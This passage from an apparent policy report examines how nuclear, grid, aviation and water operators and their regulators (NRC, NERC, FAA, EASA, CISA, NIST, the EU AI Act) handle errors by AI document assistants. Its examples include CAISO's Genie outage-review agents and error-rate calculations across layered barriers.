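The usual reply is to limit what a wrong answer can lead to. Suppose the plant wants fewer than one answer in 100,000 to result in a breach of Unit 2's limits. Testing the assistant alone would take about 300,000 questions. Now suppose that a fixed software rule fails to block a wrong limit at most once in 100 times, and that operators miss at most one in ten of those that get past it. The assistant's own error rate then needs to be below:

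0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.01

The plant can show a rate of 1% with 299 questions. Engineers can also examine the software rule directly, unlike the model, because the rule is ordinary code that does the same thing every time.

The calculation depends on the barriers failing independently. If the operators' check relied heavily on the same information as the software rule, they might miss 55% of the errors instead of 10%. The assistant's error rate would then have to be below about 0.18%, and demonstrating that would take around 1,650 questions. The plant also needs evidence for each barrier. If it has 95% confidence in each of the three figures, it can only be sure of having at least 85% confidence that all three hold.

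Littlewood and Strigini's objection therefore still applies to the assistant, but a plant can arrange the work so that it doesn't need such a low error rate. This works for time limits because planners and operators can independently find an error by checking the current specification. It works poorly for an answer such as "No earlier failures found", since no single document lists what the search missed. For those questions, the plant could let engineers use the assistant to find additional records but not to conclude that there are none.

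## What do other critical infrastructures require?

Grid operators, airlines and water companies also rely on procedures, fault histories and limits on how long equipment may stay out of service. Like the NRC, their regulators in the United States mostly regulate the work and let the company choose its search software. From December 2027, the European Union will also regulate the software itself if it counts as a "safety component".

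### Planned outages on the California grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances electricity supply and demand for about 80% of the state, according to Enlit World. A company that wants to take a power line or generator out of service sends CAISO a request, and engineers check whether the grid can manage without that equipment. The planner at Unit 2 makes much the same check before a pump is taken out of service.

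CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Salah Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, which take analysts about 40 hours to review. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which built Genie, the software CAISO now uses to help with this work.

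Genie divides the review between several agents. The last column gives illustrations of how each could mislead a reviewer:

| Task | How Genie does it | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading requests | Looks for operating terms from CAISO's own dictionary, including in free-text notes, and flags discrepancies | A note describes the problem in words the dictionary lacks |
| Finding similar outages | Compares equipment, location and procedures with past requests | The closest match predates a change to the grid |
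| Answering questions | Searches operating procedures and past data, and cites its sources | The answer omits a procedure that overrides the cited one |
| Watching critical outages | Alerts staff when conditions change | A missed problem produces no alert |
| Reporting each night | Combines the results for the next day's requests | A clean report looks the same whether or not an agent missed something |

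CAISO has the same problem with acronyms as Ontario Power Generation. Khuhro gives the example "Which outages impact COI?" A general chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance, but at CAISO it means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link.

OATI talked to more than 200 CAISO staff before it built the outage management software, and checked the software with invented test cases. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that grid operators were testing four agents one at a time in July 2025. Testing them separately makes a fault easier to trace than it would be in a finished system, but agents that pass separately can still fail together if one uses another's wrong output. The models run in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's outage data. Reviewers can see the evidence for each recommendation, and they make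 the final decision.

Genie was in daily use by the 2026 conference that Khuhro describes. Each night it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and finding a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. These figures measure the software's speed, but CAISO had planned to judge the pilot first by how much time reviewers saved. In 2025, CAISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie. Khuhro now gives the 40-hour baseline, but not how many hours reviewers need with Genie.

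Khuhro also gives no error rate. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that 5 of 500 nightly requests have a serious problem, and that Genie flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers would see about 29 flags a night, only 4 or 5 of them correct, and Genie would miss an average of one serious problem every two nights. Reviewers might start to dismiss flags and assume that unflagged requests are safe.

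Someone at the conference asked how to test for missed events. The panel suggested, among other things, comparing AI with older methods, checking each use separately, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. The first two are sound, but the third is weaker because a missed problem produces no recommendation, which leaves a reviewer with no evidence to examine. Neither Khuhro nor Latitude Media mentions a wrong answer that affected the grid, but this is weak evidence of safety because one account comes from the supplier and the other describes a pilot still in testing.

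Grid engineers can test a recommended action with conventional power-flow software, a check that nuclear planners lack. At the same conference, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described agents that call this software and rerun its analysis on an action they recommend. The calculation shows whether the action would overload a line, but it can't be used to confirm a licence limit or to check that an agent found the right procedure. Anderson also warned that out-of-date data leads to invalid answers.

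EPRI (2026) describes a smaller project of its own, aLLarMa, as an early demonstration that covers a single substation. For each question, aLLarMa shows a diagram of the connected equipment, a table of results and a language model's explanation side by side. Operators can compare the explanation with the diagram and table, but an error in the underlying data can affect all three.

### Grid rules apply to the operator's studies

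The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. They require organisations such as CAISO to study the next day's operation and to reassess actual conditions at least every 30 minutes. These duties apply whatever software helped to review an outage. If a reviewer approves a bad request because Genie missed something, the next-day study or a later half-hourly assessment may reveal the problem. By then the owner may have dismantled the equipment, and operators would have to protect the grid another way, such as by changing which generators run.

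NERC's cyber security standards apply mainly to computers whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They probably would not cover a tool that reviews tomorrow's outages, but might cover one that advises an operator on live switching. OATI runs Genie in data centres that comply with these standards anyway. Compliance helps protect the data, but it is not evidence that Genie's answers are correct.

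The 15-minute test suits a grid, where a fault can spread in seconds, but it would be a poor way to grade assistants at a nuclear plant. If an assistant gave a wrong time limit at Unit 2, the error could take days to cause a breach, so it would not count under that test.

### The same question about an aircraft

Airlines face a question much like the planner's. An aircraft may often fly with a minor item out of order if its minimum equipment list permits it. In the US, most items on the list belong to categories that set repair deadlines. Category B allows three days, category C ten and category D 120.

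The three days of category B are also 72 hours, but they exclude the day on which someone recorded the fault. If a mechanic records a fault at 10 a.m. on Monday, the airline has until midnight at the end of Thursday, 14 hours longer than if the count began at discovery. At Unit 2, the 72 hours start when the operators enter the condition. An assistant that answers "72 hours" in either industry therefore also needs to tell the user when the count begins.

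The other risks are similar. Regulators approve a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline's own list may be stricter. An assistant that searches the master list could give a longer limit than the airline is allowed to use, just as the NRC's template could mislead staff at a plant with a different licence. An entry may also permit the flight only if mechanics first do another job, such as locking a valve shut, and a short answer could omit that condition.

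Aviation rules rely mainly on current documents and signatures. Section 43.13 of the US aviation regulations requires mechanics to follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). European maintenance organisations must also work from current data, and authorised staff sign a release before the aircraft returns to service. A mechanic can't defend a wrong step by citing an assistant's answer. As in nuclear power, though, a signature protects people only if the person signing has looked at the right page.

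The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has AI guidance that sorts systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them as a team, and Level 3 systems act largely on their own. A tool that searches maintenance manuals and one that suggests which part has failed would probably both be Level 1, although the second could do more harm. EASA partly addresses this by also expecting developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a maintenance assistant, these could include the aircraft, manuals and kinds of question it covers.

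The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible, and separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. A document assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its model may stay the same for a year while its index changes every week, and a new index can change an answer as much as a new model can.

### Guidance from the cyber security agencies

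Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies ask companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

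The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They place most uses on business networks, where the models may work with data exported from the control systems. Plant record assistants mostly run there already. But the decision about Unit 2's pump also happens on the business side, when a planner copies a number into a schedule, so keeping the model off the control network doesn't prevent it.

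Several of the recommendations would help with record searches even so:

| Recommendation from CISA and its partners | What it could mean for a plant assistant |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for going back to systems without AI | Switch off answers about limits if monthly checks find too many errors, and leave ordinary search running |
| Put AI recommendations through existing change management | Treat a suggested procedure change like one from a colleague |
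| Require the vendor to disclose signs that its AI can give improper advice | Learn of another plant's wrong answer before it happens here |
| Keep control over switching AI features on or off | Refuse a new summary feature until the plant has tested it |
| Keep manual skills | Have staff practise finding documents by hand |
| Protect engineering drawings and equipment lists | Restrict who can query them, since they stay useful to an attacker for years |

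The vendor's duty to disclose may be the most useful of these. Plants already share reports of equipment faults, and a contract could extend this practice to cover search errors. If NIVA gave one plant an incomplete limit, the others could test the same question the next day.

CISA and its partners also warn that people who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. But their worked example, an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, requires reliable detection without setting a limit on missed failures. The risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, and the measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. A system could meet all three targets and still miss the most important failure. A plant that used this example as a template for a search assistant would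 need to add a target for how many relevant records the assistant may miss.

NIST is developing guidance that would apply its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April 2026. The guidance is meant to cover office computers as well as operational technology and industrial control systems, so it could apply to record assistants more directly than the CISA principles do. ANSI (2026), which coordinates US voluntary standards, lists compliance and risk monitoring with human oversight among the example uses, and software that ranks condition reports would be a similar use. The concept note imposes no requirements, but NIST has invited industry to take part, and nuclear operators could ask for tests on outdated and missing documents.

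### Is a question-answering tool a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A nuclear plant supplies electricity, so an assistant at a European plant could count as such a safety component.

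The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the start of the duties for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

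The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of what it would include and exclude. Applied to a European plant like the one with Unit 2, they suggest these results:

| Use of the assistant | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a maintenance manual | No | The Commission excludes AI that helps staff use a technical guide for network maintenance |
| Telling a planner "72 hours" | Probably not | The answer assists a person, and other barriers stand between a mistake and any harm |
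| Suggesting which part of a pump failed | Probably not | The Commission excludes predictive maintenance that is only one precaution among several |
| Detecting abnormal readings to support a decision to shut down | Probably yes | The Commission includes this kind of support for critical functions of the grid |
| Stopping work packages that exceed a safety limit | Probably yes | Its purpose is to prevent a risk |

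The second row is the hardest. A question about auxiliary feedwater is difficult to describe as a "non-safety related" aspect of user assistance, even though a supplier would argue that the assistant only helps people find things. The supplier's case therefore depends on whether a wrong answer would endanger anyone. At Unit 2, a wrong answer would endanger someone only if the later checks and the remaining equipment also failed.

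The Commission's examples favour the supplier here because they require a direct link to harm. In one example, the Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but excludes the system because the link is not direct. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas also reads the draft guidelines as excluding functions that merely inform.

Other examples suggest a broader reading. The Commission would include a tool that translates between a transport control centre and its drivers, even though the tool only passes on words. It would also include software that detects grid anomalies to support decisions about stability or shutdown, but not software that detects them for an operator to check. A supplier could probably describe the same product as serving either purpose.

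The law is also open to interpretation. The sentence that brings back dangerous AI systems applies if failure would endanger health and safety, and it does not use the word "direct". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May, two months before the definition changed. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even if a court took the broader view, the assistant might still not be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that an infrastructure system must meet several conditions to be high-risk, and being intended as a safety component is only one.

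The Act can also exempt an infrastructure system that performs only a preparatory task. According to Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't use this exemption, so a search tool that names the part to replace would not qualify, though one that lists five pages might.

### What changes if the answer is yes

The Act requires a high-risk system to have a risk management process, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Its provider must also keep monitoring it after release and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, but the provider would have to measure accuracy and disclose it to customers. No US rule requires this for an ordinary record assistant. The duties are much lighter for a tool outside the high-risk class. Organizations that use one must take measures to support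 their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

The Act requires incident reports only for serious outcomes, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. If an operator catches a wrong limit before the work starts, nobody would have to report the error, so plants would still need their own records of near misses.

A supplier's description of its product matters a great deal because the supplier determines the product's intended purpose. It has a reason to call the product "document search" even if it expects planners to copy time limits from it. If a plant then turns the product into a high-risk system, for instance by using it to approve work packages, the plant takes over the provider's duties. The original supplier must normally provide documents, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless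 it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. A European plant should check its contract for such a restriction before it extends an assistant's use.

The definition can also discourage good safeguards. An AI checker that stops unsafe schedules has a safety purpose and would probably be high-risk, while the assistant that supplied the wrong limit might not be. A plant can avoid the high-risk classification for its checker by using a fixed rule instead, such as one that blocks any limit without a citation to the current specification, because the Act doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI.

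The Act's data requirements don't cover the documents that a retrieval system searches. They set quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and a developer who trains no model has to apply them only to the test data. A plant could therefore meet every data criterion with an outdated handbook page in its search index, although the Act's duties on accuracy and risk management would probably cover such a page.

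The high-risk duties will not apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly, and replacing the language model might count as such a change. Operators therefore have a reason to install assistants early and then avoid redesigning them, even where a redesign would make them safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

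The Act treats aviation separately. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, so an airline will meet many of these requirements through aviation law.

### The sectors side by side

| Task | Consequence of an error | Time available to check | Who approves | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: scheduling work on a safety pump | A licence breach, and less protection if normal feedwater fails | Often days or weeks before the job; up to 72 hours once the pump is out of service | Plant supervisors and licensed operators; the NRC if the plant needs more time | Current specifications and quality records for the work; in the US, usually nothing in advance about the assistant |
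| Grid: approving a planned outage | Overloaded equipment, and at worst a spreading blackout | Up to 120 days in planning; minutes in live operation | The grid operator | Studies of the outage; cyber security controls for tools that could harm the grid within 15 minutes |
| Aviation: postponing a repair | A flight with less backup than the rules allow | Sometimes less than an hour before departure | Authorised maintenance staff; the captain also accepts the aircraft | The current manual and equipment list, and a signed record |
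| Water: responding to a pressure fault | Contaminated water, or none | Minutes to hours, depending on how much water is in storage | The utility's operators | In the EU, full high-risk documentation for AI that senses pressure; much less for a search of manuals |

The grid row applies where a separate organisation approves transmission outages, as CAISO does according to its *Outages* page. The owner of a line has to convince that organisation, which has its own data and studies, whereas the company running a nuclear plant approves its own work within the limits of its licence. If the line owner's assistant supplied a wrong fact, the separate organisation may catch it independently, unless both use the same assistant.

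Nuclear plants and airlines differ more in the time available than in their rules. A mechanic with 40 minutes until departure can open the equipment list but can't repeat a long search of the aircraft's history. A nuclear planner who books a job three weeks ahead has time for both. Nuclear plants can therefore apply stricter checks to planned work than airlines can at the gate, including a second search by someone who hasn't seen the assistant's answer. They lose that advantage when a pump fails unexpectedly and the 72 hours have already begun.
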